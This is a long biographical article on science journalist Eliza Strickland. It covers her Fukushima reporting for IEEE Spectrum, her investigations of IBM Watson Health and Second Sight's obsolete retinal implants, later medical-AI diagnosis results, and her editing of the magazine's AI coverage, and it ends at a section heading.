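# Eliza Strickland: career and AI reporting at IEEE Spectrum

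## Early career and the Fukushima reporting

Eliza Strickland is an American science and technology journalist who joined IEEE Spectrum in 2011 and later came to run its coverage of artificial intelligence. Spectrum, a monthly magazine with a website, is the flagship publication of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE (2012) describes itself as the world's largest technical professional organization, with fields ranging from aerospace and computing to electric power and biomedical engineering. Its members are the magazine's core readers. Only members can open the digital edition or download whole issues, but much of the website is free to anyone.

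Strickland has a master's degree in journalism from Columbia University. In 2013 she was a moderator at the annual conference of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group. According to the institute's biography of her, she had reported on the environment, science and technology for 12 years, which puts the start of her career at around 2001. Before Spectrum she was online news editor at the science magazine Discover, where she oversaw a daily science blog, according to the Computer History Museum. She was also a contributing writer for Wired's website and freelanced for The New York Times, Salon, Mother Jones, The New Republic, Sierra and Foreign Policy.

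Early on at Spectrum, she covered energy and Asia. According to the 2013 biography, she wrote about green energy, the smart grid and nuclear power. A speaker's biography for the October 2014 ScienceWriters meeting jokingly describes technology across all of Asia as her "impossible beat" and lists biomedical engineering as a second beat, including genome sequencers, mobile health tools and implants. She had already written about a retinal implant in 2011.

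Both of those biographies call her an associate editor. An undated one from the Social Science Research Council calls her a senior associate editor and lists biomedical engineering as her only beat rather than the second of two, so it probably dates from after October 2014. The short biography on Spectrum's website and the museum's biography both use the latest of the three titles, senior editor, and list AI first among her subjects.

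### From running explainer to reconstruction

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, 250 kilometers northeast of Tokyo. Strickland's explainer on what had gone wrong there ran on Spectrum's website and was updated as news came in until 13 May. A Turkish engineering magazine translated it in 2013 as *Japon Nükleer Reaktörlerinde Yanlış Giden Neydi?*

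Strickland's account starts with how the plant was supposed to work. Fukushima Daiichi had six boiling water reactors, three running on the day of the accident and three down for maintenance. In each reactor, uranium fuel sits in long, thin zirconium-alloy rods inside a steel pressure vessel. Fission heats the water around the rods, and the steam turns turbines. A second steel shell, the primary containment vessel, surrounds the pressure vessel. If the pressure climbs too high, operators can release steam into a doughnut-shaped chamber attached to this shell. A large box of steel and concrete encloses everything.

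When the magnitude 9 earthquake hit, control rods slid in among the fuel rods and stopped the chain reaction, as designed. But the reactors were still not safe, because the radioactive by-products of fission kept giving off heat. Cold water had to keep circulating to remove it, and the pumps needed electricity.

The explainer was limited to what the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had announced. TEPCO did not confirm until 12 May, two months after the accident, that fuel in reactor 1 had melted. By autumn, enough information was public for a more ambitious article. Strickland's *24 hours at Fukushima* (2011), published in the November issue, is an eight-page account of the first day, focused on reactor 1.

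### The first 24 hours

According to the magazine's summary of the article's opening on Newswise, a press-release service, the earthquake brought down power lines and cut the plant off from the national grid. Before the tsunami arrived, operators deliberately shut down an emergency cooling system because it was cooling the reactor too fast. That decision looks terrible in hindsight, and a reader highlighted it in a blog post with the same title as the article, *24 hours at Fukushima* (2011). A commenter on *Blow-By-Blow Account of the Fukushima Accident*, a discussion on the technology news forum Slashdot, defended the operators, arguing that cold water on hot metal causes thermal stress and that they had reason to expect a three-meter wave.

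The tsunami arrived 41 minutes after the earthquake. Another Slashdot reader posted a passage, apparently from the article, that describes how it flooded the plant. A tidal gauge recorded the first wave, at 3:27 p.m., at 4 meters above normal. Much higher waves destroyed the gauge at 3:35, and TEPCO employees later estimated their height at 14 meters by measuring water stains on the buildings. The water smashed the pumps that used seawater to carry heat away, burst the doors of the turbine buildings and flooded the power panels inside. Of the plant's 12 diesel generators, six stopped when their basements flooded, and five more stopped because water had soaked their distribution panels. The last one was on the first floor of a building near reactor 6, with all its equipment above the water line, and it kept running. It helped reactors 5 and 6 avoid serious damage.

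The rest of the plant was now in a full station blackout. Few instruments in the control rooms worked, and operators could not tell how much water still covered the fuel. MetaFilter's *24 Hours at Fukushima* (2011), a discussion thread on a community website, preserves the article's account of what they tried. Workers took batteries from cars in the parking lots, carried them to the control rooms and studied wiring diagrams, hoping to get a reading of the water level. The log that engineers wrote on a control-room whiteboard, which the documentary series Frontline later showed, is consistent with this account. They declared a nuclear emergency at 15:42, lost the water-level readings at 15:50, and recorded at 16:36 that they could inject no water.

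Help from outside was slow because emergency equipment had to reach the plant on roads full of people leaving the area. The plant's power failure had also disabled the electric security locks on doors and fences, so workers had to break them to bring equipment through.

Meanwhile, the water inside reactor 1 boiled away. The exposed zirconium rods reacted with the steam and produced hydrogen, and the pressure rose. Workers needed to vent the gas, but the vents normally ran on electricity. WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, describes volunteers in hazmat suits working in relays in pitch darkness to open the vent by hand. They succeeded after hours of trying. On 12 March, hydrogen exploded and blew the roof off the reactor building, and the debris tore through the cable that workers had laid to restore power.

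### Where it could have gone differently

Strickland's article tells a story, but she also uses it to argue against the "normal accidents" hypothesis of Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist who studied the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Perrow held that a nuclear plant is a tightly coupled system, in which an occasional catastrophic failure is inevitable. In the long extract that a former software safety engineer posted in *Looking at Day 1 of the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* (2011), Strickland concedes that the chain of mishaps looks like a textbook case. But she argues that there were clear inflection points on the first day when a minor difference would have kept events from spiraling. Had the emergency generators stood on upper floors, she writes, "the disaster would have stopped before it began." She is more careful about venting, writing that if workers had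 vented reactor 1 sooner, the plant "might well" have escaped the rest of the destruction.

The surviving generator near reactor 6 is good evidence for the first point because it was in effect a test of the idea at the same plant on the same day. Even so, "would have" looks too strong. Five generators failed because their panels got wet, so the panels would have had to move upstairs too. The wave had also wrecked the seawater pumps, which restoring electricity would not have fixed. One Slashdot commenter suspected that the designers had put the electrical systems low down because of earthquakes, in which case the cheap fix would have left them more exposed to shaking. Her case that design choices mattered still stands, but averting the disaster would have been harder than moving one row of machines. Her case also doesn't quite refute Perrow's claim that such systems will fail sooner or later,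 since an accident can be avoidable at many points and still belong to a class of accidents that keeps happening.

The generators were the first of six lessons in the article. The others:

- A cooling system meant to work without power should have no part that needs power to operate it.
- Power trucks should stand on the site or very close to it.
- Crucial instruments should have their own secure batteries.
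- Hydrogen recombiners, devices that turn the gas back into steam without electricity, belong at the tops of reactor buildings, where hydrogen collects.
- Vent lines should carry filters that need no power, so that operators can release gas without harming the people who live nearby.

The blogger who listed these lessons liked the one about cooling systems best because it described a flaw that any plant operator could look for. He found the lesson about power trucks less persuasive. He pointed out that the same 14-meter wave would have hit trucks parked beside the plant, and that it carried off much sturdier things.

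### Working without the company

In a paragraph that the research blog beSpacific reprinted, Strickland says that TEPCO cited a government investigation, refused to let its workers talk and was "barely answering questions about the accident." She describes piecing the story together "as best we can" to help engineers learn from the disaster.

*From Three Mile Island to Fukushima Daiichi* (Zorpette, 2014), an editorial by one of Spectrum's editors, recounts Strickland's attempts to interview TEPCO, and a Turkish translation in EMO Ankara Şubesi Haber Bülteni (2014), an engineers' newsletter, gives the details. Strickland asked the company for interviews soon after the accident, but it turned her down for months. On her first reporting trip, it finally gave her one hour, most of which was uninformative. Zorpette compares this with 1979, when Spectrum sent the editor Ellis Rubinstein to Babcock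 & Wilcox, which made the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The firm gave him an office at its nuclear headquarters and kept him updated with data and simulations, and he checked what he learned with regulators, other nuclear companies and academics.

Strickland had nothing like that, and TEPCO's refusal was not aimed at her or at the trade press, since Frontline's requests to interview plant workers also failed. Her article is therefore a synthesis. A Slashdot commenter made this point under the heading "Nothing new here," writing that the facts were already known, but only to people willing to read through long reports, and that this was "a more dramatic summary." That undersells the article, because putting scattered reports into one sequence lets a reader see which failure led to which. But the article is only as authoritative as the reports it draws on. On 30 November a reader in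 the MetaFilter thread posted news of a new analysis, according to which most of reactor 1's fuel had gone through the bottom of the pressure vessel and into the concrete below. Strickland had anticipated revisions of this kind, writing at the end of the article that more would come out as TEPCO released details of the first days.

Other readers criticized the framing. One on Slashdot argued that the real failure came in the decades before 2011, when TEPCO and the government knew of several risks but did not address them because of money. A 24-hour account is poorly suited to showing that. Another reader thought that once the earthquake had struck, very little could have prevented most of what followed, which is nearly the opposite of Strickland's view.

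The article changed the mind of a MetaFilter reader who had defended the official version in the weeks after the accident. "I was wrong," he wrote on 12 November. He had assumed that once the people in charge knew the generators were stuck in traffic, somebody would call for an airlift. The article convinced him that the people in charge had known the situation was much worse than they were telling the public, and he apologized to the site's members in Japan.

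### The special report and the award

"24 Hours at Fukushima" led a 20-page special report titled "Fukushima and the Future of Nuclear Power." In another part of the report, IEEE Spectrum's *What Next for Nuclear?*, eight experts answered questions. Martin Virgilio of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that American plants could run for four to eight hours without off-site power and that the regulator wanted much longer. Asked about new rules, Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, complained that the commission did not enforce the old ones, and cited 47 reactors that failed its fire-protection regulations. Neil Wilmshurst of the Electric Power Research Institute drew a narrower engineering lesson from Japan, that equipment from the unit next door is not always available to a reactor in trouble. The panel leaned toward the industry, with half of its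 members coming from a reactor maker, two nuclear trade associations and the power companies' research institute.

According to the Breakthrough Institute's biography, Strickland managed Spectrum's Fukushima coverage and produced the special report. IEEE Spectrum's *Assignment* (2011), a note in the same November issue, says that nearly every member of staff contributed to the coverage, and that Spectrum was able to break as many stories as it did because of John Boyd, who reported for the magazine from Japan. The two accounts are compatible if Strickland ran the project and wrote its main article while Boyd supplied much of the news from the ground.

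On 3 May 2012 Spectrum won a National Magazine Award for general excellence for its September, October and November 2011 issues, the last of which contained the Fukushima special report. It won in the "thought-leader" category, which covers small-circulation general-interest magazines and literary, scholarly and professional ones. The other finalists were The American Scholar, Aperture, The New Republic and Virginia Quarterly Review. The American Society of Magazine Editors' official list, *National Magazine Awards 2012 Winners Announced* (2012), names the magazine, its editor in chief, Susan Hassler, and the three issues. The New Yorker won the society's separate prize for reporting that year, and New York won the one for single-topic issues.

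The award went to Spectrum for several issues, so Strickland's biographies say that the special report "helped" or that the magazine won "based in part" on it. Zorpette, writing as a colleague, links Strickland's article more directly to the award, the fifth of its kind in the magazine's history. The first went to the Three Mile Island issue. Spectrum had also won a Jesse H. Neal Award for best news coverage in March 2012, specifically for its reporting on Fukushima.

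### Back to Japan

In 2013 the Social Science Research Council gave Strickland an Abe Fellowship for Journalists, which paid for a long reporting stay in Japan. Her Breakthrough Institute biography, which describes her as having just returned, gives the length of the stay as two months, while her biography for the ScienceWriters meeting a year later gives it as six weeks. Rounding up could explain the difference.

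Strickland's feature on the cleanup appeared in the March 2014 issue as "Fukushima's Next 40 Years" and on the website on 28 February as *Dismantling Fukushima* (2014). IEEE Spectrum's *In the Hot Zone* (2014), a note in the same issue, records that she visited evacuated towns in Fukushima Prefecture for the feature.

After the 2011 article on how the plant was wrecked, Strickland wrote a feature on how to dismantle it. According to the feature's opening page in IEEE Spectrum (2014), nobody could get close enough to reactor 1 to see where the melted fuel had gone. In parts of the building's top floor, a cleanup worker would receive a full year's permitted dose of radiation in one hour. Strickland put the job at 40 years and US $15 billion. Zorpette's editorial in the same issue gives a figure near $250 billion, which includes lost assets and opportunities. Earlier accidents offered little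 guidance. The Soviet authorities had entombed the Chernobyl reactor in concrete, and at Three Mile Island the one melted core had stayed inside its pressure vessel. Lake Barrett, who directed the Three Mile Island site during that cleanup and was now a consultant on this one, told her that Fukushima had three melted cores, some of the fuel on the floor, and wrecked buildings around them.

TEPCO planned to first map the radiation, using robots such as the American-made PackBot, then clear debris and scrub surfaces, remove the spent fuel from its storage pools and plug the leaks. TEPCO had to finish these steps before it could flood the containment structures and break up the melted fuel under water. Its officials admitted that they did not yet know how to do much of this work. Workers had already begun lifting 1,533 fuel assemblies out of the pool at reactor 4 in November 2013, and they expected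 to need a year.

Water was the most difficult problem, according to the feature in IEEE Spectrum (2014). About 400 metric tons of groundwater flowed into the basements every day and mixed with radioactive cooling water, and TEPCO had more than 1,000 tanks on the site to hold it. Treatment removed most of the radioactive elements but left traces of tritium, a form of hydrogen. Barrett thought that releasing the treated water into the Pacific would pose a negligible threat but would be "a public relations disaster." Local fishermen were already protesting the idea.

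TEPCO had become easier to talk to by this time. Shunichi Suzuki, who ran research and development for the decommissioning, told her how hard it would be for a swimming robot to find the leaks. A sidebar with Strickland's initials opens in a mock-up control room at Fukushima Daini, the sister plant 10 kilometers down the coast, where workers grip metal rails during an earthquake drill, though the floor doesn't move. She presents the drills as part of the utilities' campaign to persuade the country to reopen its reactors. Japan's 54 reactors had supplied about 30 percent of its electricity before the accident, and none was running when she wrote.

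The same sidebar describes a setup that effectively meets the blogger's objection about power trucks. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear station in the world, TEPCO had put truck-mounted gas turbines on a hill 35 meters above the sea that could power the reactors for two days. They were close to the plant, as she had recommended in her third lesson, and well above the reach of a wave like the one in 2011. The company was also building a 15-meter sea wall. The local government had still not agreed to a restart, and in a recent newspaper poll nearly 60 percent of Japanese respondents disagreed with the national government's pro-nuclear policies.

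## Investigating medical technology: IBM Watson and the bionic eye

Strickland came to artificial intelligence through biomedical engineering, one of her beats. The most famous attempt to bring AI into hospitals in the 2010s was IBM's. Her investigation of it, *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, appeared on 2 April 2019. That month Packt Hub, a technology publisher's news site, gave her title as senior associate editor. By early 2022, when she and the journalist Mark Harris published an investigation of an abandoned retinal implant, the radio program Science Friday introduced her as a senior editor. In both investigations she examined what had become of a technology that had received glowing publicity.

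### IBM's plan for an AI doctor

In February 2011, IBM's Watson computer system beat two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM scientist David Ferrucci had pitched the project in 2006, according to Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* (2021). He wanted to advance natural language processing, the field of AI that deals with human language. The day after the match, IBM announced that it would apply the technology to medicine and have its first products ready in 18 to 24 months, according to a passage from Strickland's article quoted on doctordalai (2019), a retired radiologist's blog. However, the star scientist behind Watson had a warning for the company, Lohr (2021) writes in the New York Times article *What Ever Happened to IBM’s Watson*.

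The plan had some logic, because a machine that could handle quiz clues might also be able to read medical records. According to Packt Hub's summary, about 80 percent of a typical patient's record is unstructured text, such as doctors' notes and discharge summaries, full of jargon and shorthand. At a demonstration in 2014, IBM gave Watson a bizarre collection of symptoms, and Watson listed possible diagnoses. Strickland writes that such a system seemed able to cut diagnostic errors and ease shortages of doctors by helping them work faster.

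### Reading like an oncologist

IBM's work on cancer is Strickland's main example. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained a system that became the commercial product Watson for Oncology in 2015. In Houston, MD Anderson Cancer Center worked with IBM on a separate tool, Oncology Expert Advisor, and got as far as testing it in the leukemia department.

IBM and the New York doctors expected Watson for Oncology to learn from published cancer research and the health records of real patients. It would examine hundreds of variables, including tumor characteristics, treatments and outcomes, and find patterns that no doctor had noticed. It would also keep up with the journal articles published every day.

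Watson could soon scan an article about a clinical study and pick out the main result. But Mark Kris, the lung cancer specialist who led Sloan Kettering's side of the work, told Strickland that the information that changes a doctor's practice may not be the study's main point. His example was a drug that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration approved in 2018 for tumors anywhere in the body that have a particular genetic mutation. The evidence came from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors now wanted to test every lung cancer patient for the gene, but four patients would be too few to change Watson's conclusions.

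Four patients alone are weak evidence, and a system would usually be right to ignore them. The oncologists presumably looked beyond those four because the drug targets a mutation rather than an organ, which made the other 51 patients relevant too. By Kris's account, Watson could only gather statistics about main outcomes, so it could not make that connection.

The Sloan Kettering doctors got around the problem by writing "synthetic cases," invented patients with chosen characteristics, for Watson to learn from. The health news site STAT had already reported in 2017 that Watson's treatment recommendations came exclusively from training by human overseers. Scientific American also ran that investigation, as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. A hospital that bought Watson for Oncology was therefore getting the opinions of doctors at one very good cancer center,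 which may be worth paying for, but not hidden patterns found in the records of thousands of patients.

The records caused more trouble because entries were missing, ambiguous or out of order. In a 2018 paper in The Oncologist, the MD Anderson team reported that its tool extracted clear concepts, such as a diagnosis, with 90 to 96 percent accuracy. Accuracy was only 63 to 65 percent for information that depended on time, such as the sequence of a patient's therapies, which an oncologist needs to choose the next treatment.

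Ari Caroline, who worked on the Watson project at Sloan Kettering, explains in Aventine's podcast *How IBM's Big Bet Failed* why the notes matter so much. Doctors treating breast cancer need to know whether a tumor is HER2-positive, meaning it has a certain biomarker. The diagnosis code in the electronic record leaves this out, so doctors write it in free text.

IBM's partners also hoped Watson would compare each new patient with thousands of earlier ones, but medicine's standard of evidence was an obstacle. If software found in hospital records that a certain type of patient did better on a certain drug, doctors would regard that as a correlation. The MD Anderson tool gave only advice based on official guidelines and published studies.

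Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School gave an example on the same podcast that suggests the doctors were right to be careful. White men between 50 and 65 with a low white blood cell count have a less than 3 percent chance of dying within three years if their blood was tested at three in the afternoon, but a 53 percent chance if it was tested at three in the morning. Hospitals draw blood at that hour from people who already look very ill. Software without this information would find a strong pattern and could easily learn the wrong thing from it.

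### What the projects produced

According to Dark Daily, a clinical laboratory news site that summarized Strickland's article, IBM had announced almost 50 partnerships and projects in medical AI since Watson played on *Jeopardy!*, and most of them were unsuccessful. None of the projects announced on the first day led to a commercial product. In a 2016 audit, the University of Texas found that MD Anderson had spent $62 million on its tool before canceling it.

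The diagnostic tool never reached the market either. Ajay Royyuru, IBM's vice president of health care and life sciences research, told Strickland that there was no business case for it because experts already diagnose pretty well. "Diagnosis is not the place to go," he said. Strickland contrasted this with a 2015 report in which the U.S. National Academies called better diagnosis a public health imperative.

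Watson for Oncology did reach hospitals, and much of the evidence IBM cited for it came from concordance studies, which measure how often Watson's suggested treatment matches the one a hospital's own oncologists chose. The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care* described the agreement as high. But because these studies use the doctors' choices as the standard, even perfect agreement could not show that Watson improves on them, and low agreement does not show who was wrong. IBM attributed disagreements in one region to its different treatment guidelines and drug supply. That is plausible, but it also means that advice from New York will sometimes be of little use elsewhere.

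Strickland objected that no study had yet shown that Watson benefited patients. Robert Wachter, who chaired the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told her he would count it as a success if an article in the New England Journal of Medicine showed that patients did better, or that a hospital saved money, because of Watson.

She did find one product that seemed useful, Watson for Genomics. Genetics laboratories gave it a list of a patient's mutations, and within minutes it produced a report of relevant drugs and clinical trials. The task is narrow and the input tidy, which avoids most of the difficulties above. Even so, Babu Guda, a bioinformatics researcher at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, complained to Gizmodo, as quoted by Dark Daily, that nobody would know how accurate the results were until IBM published large studies.

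John Kelly, an IBM executive vice president who had overseen Watson, replied to the criticism in Strickland's article. He said that bringing AI into health care was difficult but IBM was doing it, and that its products changed as the company learned. IBM also disputed allegations that Watson for Oncology had given dangerous advice. Casey Ross, who covered the story for STAT, says on the Aventine podcast that internal documents did mention unsafe recommendations. But he never found an example of a patient being harmed, and a doctor always made the final decision.

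Strickland attributed the failure to a "fundamental mismatch" between what machine learning seemed to offer and what doctors could use. Caroline puts more of the blame on IBM. He had expected joint research, but the company's corporate side wanted patient data and doctors' time, and when his team pointed out errors, IBM made small adjustments. Wachter's complaint to Strickland that IBM had come in "with marketing first, product second" fits both explanations. A slower research project would have encountered the same messy records, but before IBM had sold the product to hospitals.

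By 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or scaled back their cancer projects with Watson, according to MM+M, a medical marketing magazine. IBM had spent more than $4 billion on companies with medical data, and its Watson Health division was bringing in about $1 billion a year without making a profit, according to *What happened to IBM's Watson healthcare push and what the future holds* in Becker's Hospital Review. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the division's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, which renamed it Merative.

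### Diagnosis in 2026

The article's judgment of language software is now out of date. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Strickland that such software was "still incredibly worse than humans." On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal Science and an announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on very hard cases.

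Most medical AI takes in all of a patient's symptoms and results at once. MAI-DxO works in steps, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). A program called an orchestrator runs a simulated panel of clinical experts. The panel decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical exam. It orders tests, considers the results and orders more if necessary, revising its hypotheses as it goes.

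The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published, and on a second set closer to what an emergency department normally sees. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

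MAI-DxO scored 80 percent on the emergency cases, while physicians scored 47 percent. A version that used tests sparingly still scored 81 percent on the complex cases.

Much of the improvement came from more powerful language models and a smaller part from the orchestrator, according to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's report. The best scores came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. So the gain is largest in the ability that Bengio found lacking, and Royyuru's view that diagnosis was not the place to go looks wrong in hindsight.

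Wachter's demand for proof that patients do better still applies. The physicians in the study were generalists working alone, while cases this hard normally go to specialists or teams, and all the patients were simulated. The doctordalai post illustrates why experimental results may not hold in practice, citing the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner's account of older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Early studies suggested that it would find 20 percent more cancers. In one very large later study, biopsies rose by 20 percent, but the number of cancers found rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per thousand. Oakden-Rayner attributes this to doctors being more vigilant in an experiment than when they use the software every day. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare the system's assessments with those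 of physicians.

### The bionic eye

Strickland's second investigation began with a favorable article she had written for Spectrum in 2011 about a retinal implant from Second Sight Medical Products, a California company. The article featured Barbara Campbell, a New Yorker who had been completely blind since her 30s because of retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease. With the implant, she could make out lights and rough shapes.

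The Argus II implant does the job of the retina's dead light-sensing cells. Strickland and Harris describe how it works in "Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported," which the forum user Ubiquitous (2022) reposted in February. A small camera on a pair of glasses sends video down a wire to a processing unit on the user's belt. The unit reduces the images to patterns of 60 black-and-white pixels and returns them to the glasses. The glasses transmit the patterns wirelessly to an antenna on the eye's outer surface, which passes them to 60 electrodes on the retina. The electrodes stimulate the eye several times a second, and the user sees flashes of light that correspond to the scene.

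Users had to learn the bionic eye's artificial vision as a new sense. Some could see the white stripes of a crosswalk, but others struggled with basic shapes. The device cost around $150,000 in the United States, and one patient put the total with surgery and rehabilitation at $497,000. Second Sight still lost money on the device, according to company cofounder Robert Greenberg.

Late in 2020 Strickland wrote a blog post about Second Sight's next project, a brain implant called Orion. Strickland and Harris recall in *How an investigation gave voice to people whose bionic eye implants went obsolete* that the post had a few lines about the company suspending production of the Argus II and nearly going out of business. The company did not answer her emails and calls. She began to wonder about the Argus II users and suggested to Harris, a longtime contributing editor at Spectrum, that they investigate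 together.

The work took a year. They started with the cheerful news stories about the implant, which often named patients, and tracked down nearly a dozen of those patients, including Campbell, through public data and social media. They also found former employees through LinkedIn and located the website that had auctioned the company's equipment. Second Sight's filings with the financial regulator showed how little money it had left. The company's leaders refused interviews, as TEPCO had after Fukushima, but Greenberg, who had left the company, agreed to talk.

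Because the reporters started from success stories, most of the patients they found had been presented in publicity as satisfied. Their complaints are therefore harder to attribute to a bad experience with the device itself. But a handful of interviews cannot show how common those complaints were.

Aries Arditi, a principal investigator in the clinical trial, told the reporters that his research had shown weaknesses in the vision the device provided and that Second Sight would not let him publish it. The company says it disagreed with his analysis and discouraged him from publishing. A reporter profiling a delighted trial participant, as Strickland had in 2011, could easily have missed this.

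### What happened to the patients

On 18 July 2019 Second Sight told patients by letter that it was phasing out the Argus II to concentrate on Orion, which stimulates the brain's visual cortex directly. It promised to keep its full support staff. On 30 March 2020 it laid off most of its remaining employees, and within weeks its equipment was up for auction. It told none of its patients, although more than 350 people around the world had its implants in their eyes.

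One of them was Ross Doerr, who had received his implant in 2019 and was expecting a software upgrade. He learned that it was not coming when he called his rehabilitation therapist, who had just lost her job. Early in 2020 he developed severe vertigo, and his doctor wanted an MRI scan to rule out a brain stem tumor. An MRI machine's magnetic field can interact with the implant, so the people running the scan have to check with the manufacturer first. Nobody at Second Sight was answering. Doerr had a CT scan instead, which found nothing, and he told Spectrum that he still did not know whether he had a tumor.

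In the Netherlands, Jeroen Perk used his Argus II for up to nine hours a day. In November 2020 the processing unit fell from his belt and shattered. He considered having the implant removed, then asked other European users for spare parts. A patient who had given up on the device and a doctor with a spare unit helped him, and by February 2021 he could see with it again. "I never have any regrets about doing this," he said.

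Perk's solution works only for the parts outside the body. Campbell's implant had shut down for good in 2013, while she was changing subway trains, and she left it in her eye to avoid the risk of another operation. Strickland and Harris open the article with this scene, but it is a poor example of abandonment. Second Sight was still in business then and tried to repair her system, so her case shows that a failure could be permanent even with the company's support.

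The medical risks were harder to establish. In May 2021, Strickland and Harris filed a Freedom of Information Act request with the FDA for a long-term study of 30 patients, and they were still waiting for it when they published. But they learned that the study had recorded 36 serious and 152 nonserious adverse events over 12 years. They also analyzed all 90 reports on the Argus II in the FDA's public database of device problems. Nearly 80 percent of these reports mentioned surgery, for reasons including bleeding and detached retinas.

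That figure is a count of reported problems, not patients, and the FDA warns that the reports may be duplicates or inaccurate. The article also includes a more reassuring figure, that 83 percent of the 244 people who received the implant after its approval had no serious event within two years. About one in six did, and a patient with a serious problem has good reason to want a manufacturer that answers calls.

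### Letters and a merger

Second Sight told Spectrum that with a smaller workforce it had been "unable to continue the previous level of support and communication." Before publication, Spectrum's inquiries led the company to write to users and doctors in the United States, offering what virtual support it could and replacement glasses and processing units from a limited stock. It could not repair or replace the implants.

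Days before the article went to press, Second Sight announced a merger with Nano Precision Medical, a company developing a drug-delivery implant. Strickland and Harris interviewed Nano Precision's chief executive, Adam Mendelsohn, and rewrote the story. He said he would try to do what was ethically right, but he ruled out reviving Argus II sales and gave no timeline for Orion. After publication, he told the BBC that he intended to make the issues in the article "one of our priorities."

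The article also started a discussion about what such companies owe their customers. *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg's post on an Oxford ethics blog, compares the implants to "smart" products that stop working when the manufacturer ends support. A patient, however, cannot simply throw an implant away and buy another brand. Doerr doubted that anyone would now trust Second Sight's marketing for Orion, and was glad that his own device was in his retina and not his brain.

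A few months after publication, Strickland and Harris wrote that Second Sight had neither the equipment nor the expert staff to build more implants, so Argus II users would be blind again once their current ones failed. The merger went through in August 2022. The combined company, Vivani Medical, put the Orion work into a subsidiary called Cortigent.

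## Editing the magazine's coverage of AI

The editor of a beat decides which subjects to cover, finds writers for them and edits their drafts. She also writes some articles, but most of her work appears under other people's names, so it is hard to say exactly when Strickland took over AI coverage at Spectrum.

She had the job by March 2024, when she spoke at SXSW, a technology and culture festival in Austin, Texas. Her speaker page, SXSW's *Eliza Strickland*, states that she "manages Spectrum's coverage of AI." It lists AI ethics, AI alignment and the effects of AI on society as her particular interests, and neurotechnology as her specialty within biomedical engineering. SXSW notes that participants supply these descriptions, so this one probably came from her or the magazine. According to the Computer History Museum, she also hosts podcasts, makes radio segments and moderates talks.

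### Fifteen years of bylines

Her bylines suggest that the change of subject began well before 2024. Nelson Beebe of the University of Utah compiles lists of everything in the print magazine. The table counts the articles under Strickland's name alone in two of these lists, Beebe (2020), *A Complete Bibliography of Publications in IEEE Spectrum (2010–2019)*, and Beebe (2025), *A Complete Bibliography of Publications in IEEE Spectrum (2020–2029)*. The last column is a judgment based on the titles and includes articles on face recognition, deepfakes and biased medical algorithms.

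| Year | Print articles under her name alone | About AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 8 | 0 |
| 2013 | 9 | 1 |
| 2014 | 11 | 0 |
| 2015 | 2 | 0 |
| 2016 | 12 | 0 |
| 2017 | 11 | 2 |
| 2018 | 8 | 3 |
| 2019 | 7 | 4 |
| 2020 | 2 | 2 |
| 2021 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 | 2 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025, to August | 2 | 1 |

Only one of Strickland's first 48 articles was about AI, a 2013 news story on whether an AI could get into the University of Tokyo. In 2016 she was still writing about river dolphins in the Ganges, artificial kidneys and India's startup boom. Eight of her 11 articles in 2017 were on medicine or brain technology.

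Two of the three AI articles in 2018 were also medical, one on hospitals using AI to predict sepsis and one on making medical AI trustworthy. In 2019 she published the Watson investigation and three AI articles unrelated to medicine, which covered AI agents playing hide-and-seek at OpenAI, AI research in the video game Minecraft, and a contest testing whether the best systems were as smart as a mouse, a crow or a chimp. So AI had become her main subject in print by 2019, whatever her formal duties were.

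After that her solo bylines nearly disappear, partly because from about 2021 Beebe often lists a whole news section as one item with several authors. Strickland is among them in September 2021, August 2022 and several later issues. But the drop began in 2020, when he was still listing most news stories separately. Both of her solo articles that year ran in January. In October she and Glenn Zorpette introduced a group of articles on technology and COVID-19, most of them by other people. She seems to have been writing less and editing more, though the list isn't proof of that.

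The count also leaves out everything that ran only on the website, such as the 2020 blog post that led to the bionic eye investigation, and every article she edited, although editing makes up most of an editor's work.

### The Great AI Reckoning

In October 2021 Spectrum published a special report on AI called "The Great AI Reckoning." Strickland wrote its overview, *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, and Beebe lists her as the only author. She refers readers to these other articles:

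- "How Deep Learning Works," a primer by Samuel K. Moore, David Schneider and Strickland
- "Seven Revealing Ways AIs Fail," by Charles Choi
- "Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns," by Neil Thompson and three colleagues
- "How the U.S. Army Is Turning Robots Into Team Players," by Evan Ackerman
- "How DeepMind Is Reinventing the Robot," by Tom Chivers

None of these credits names the report's editor. Strickland probably helped plan the report, because her overview ties the other articles into one argument, and a magazine usually gives that task to one of the planners.

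### Rules against neural networks

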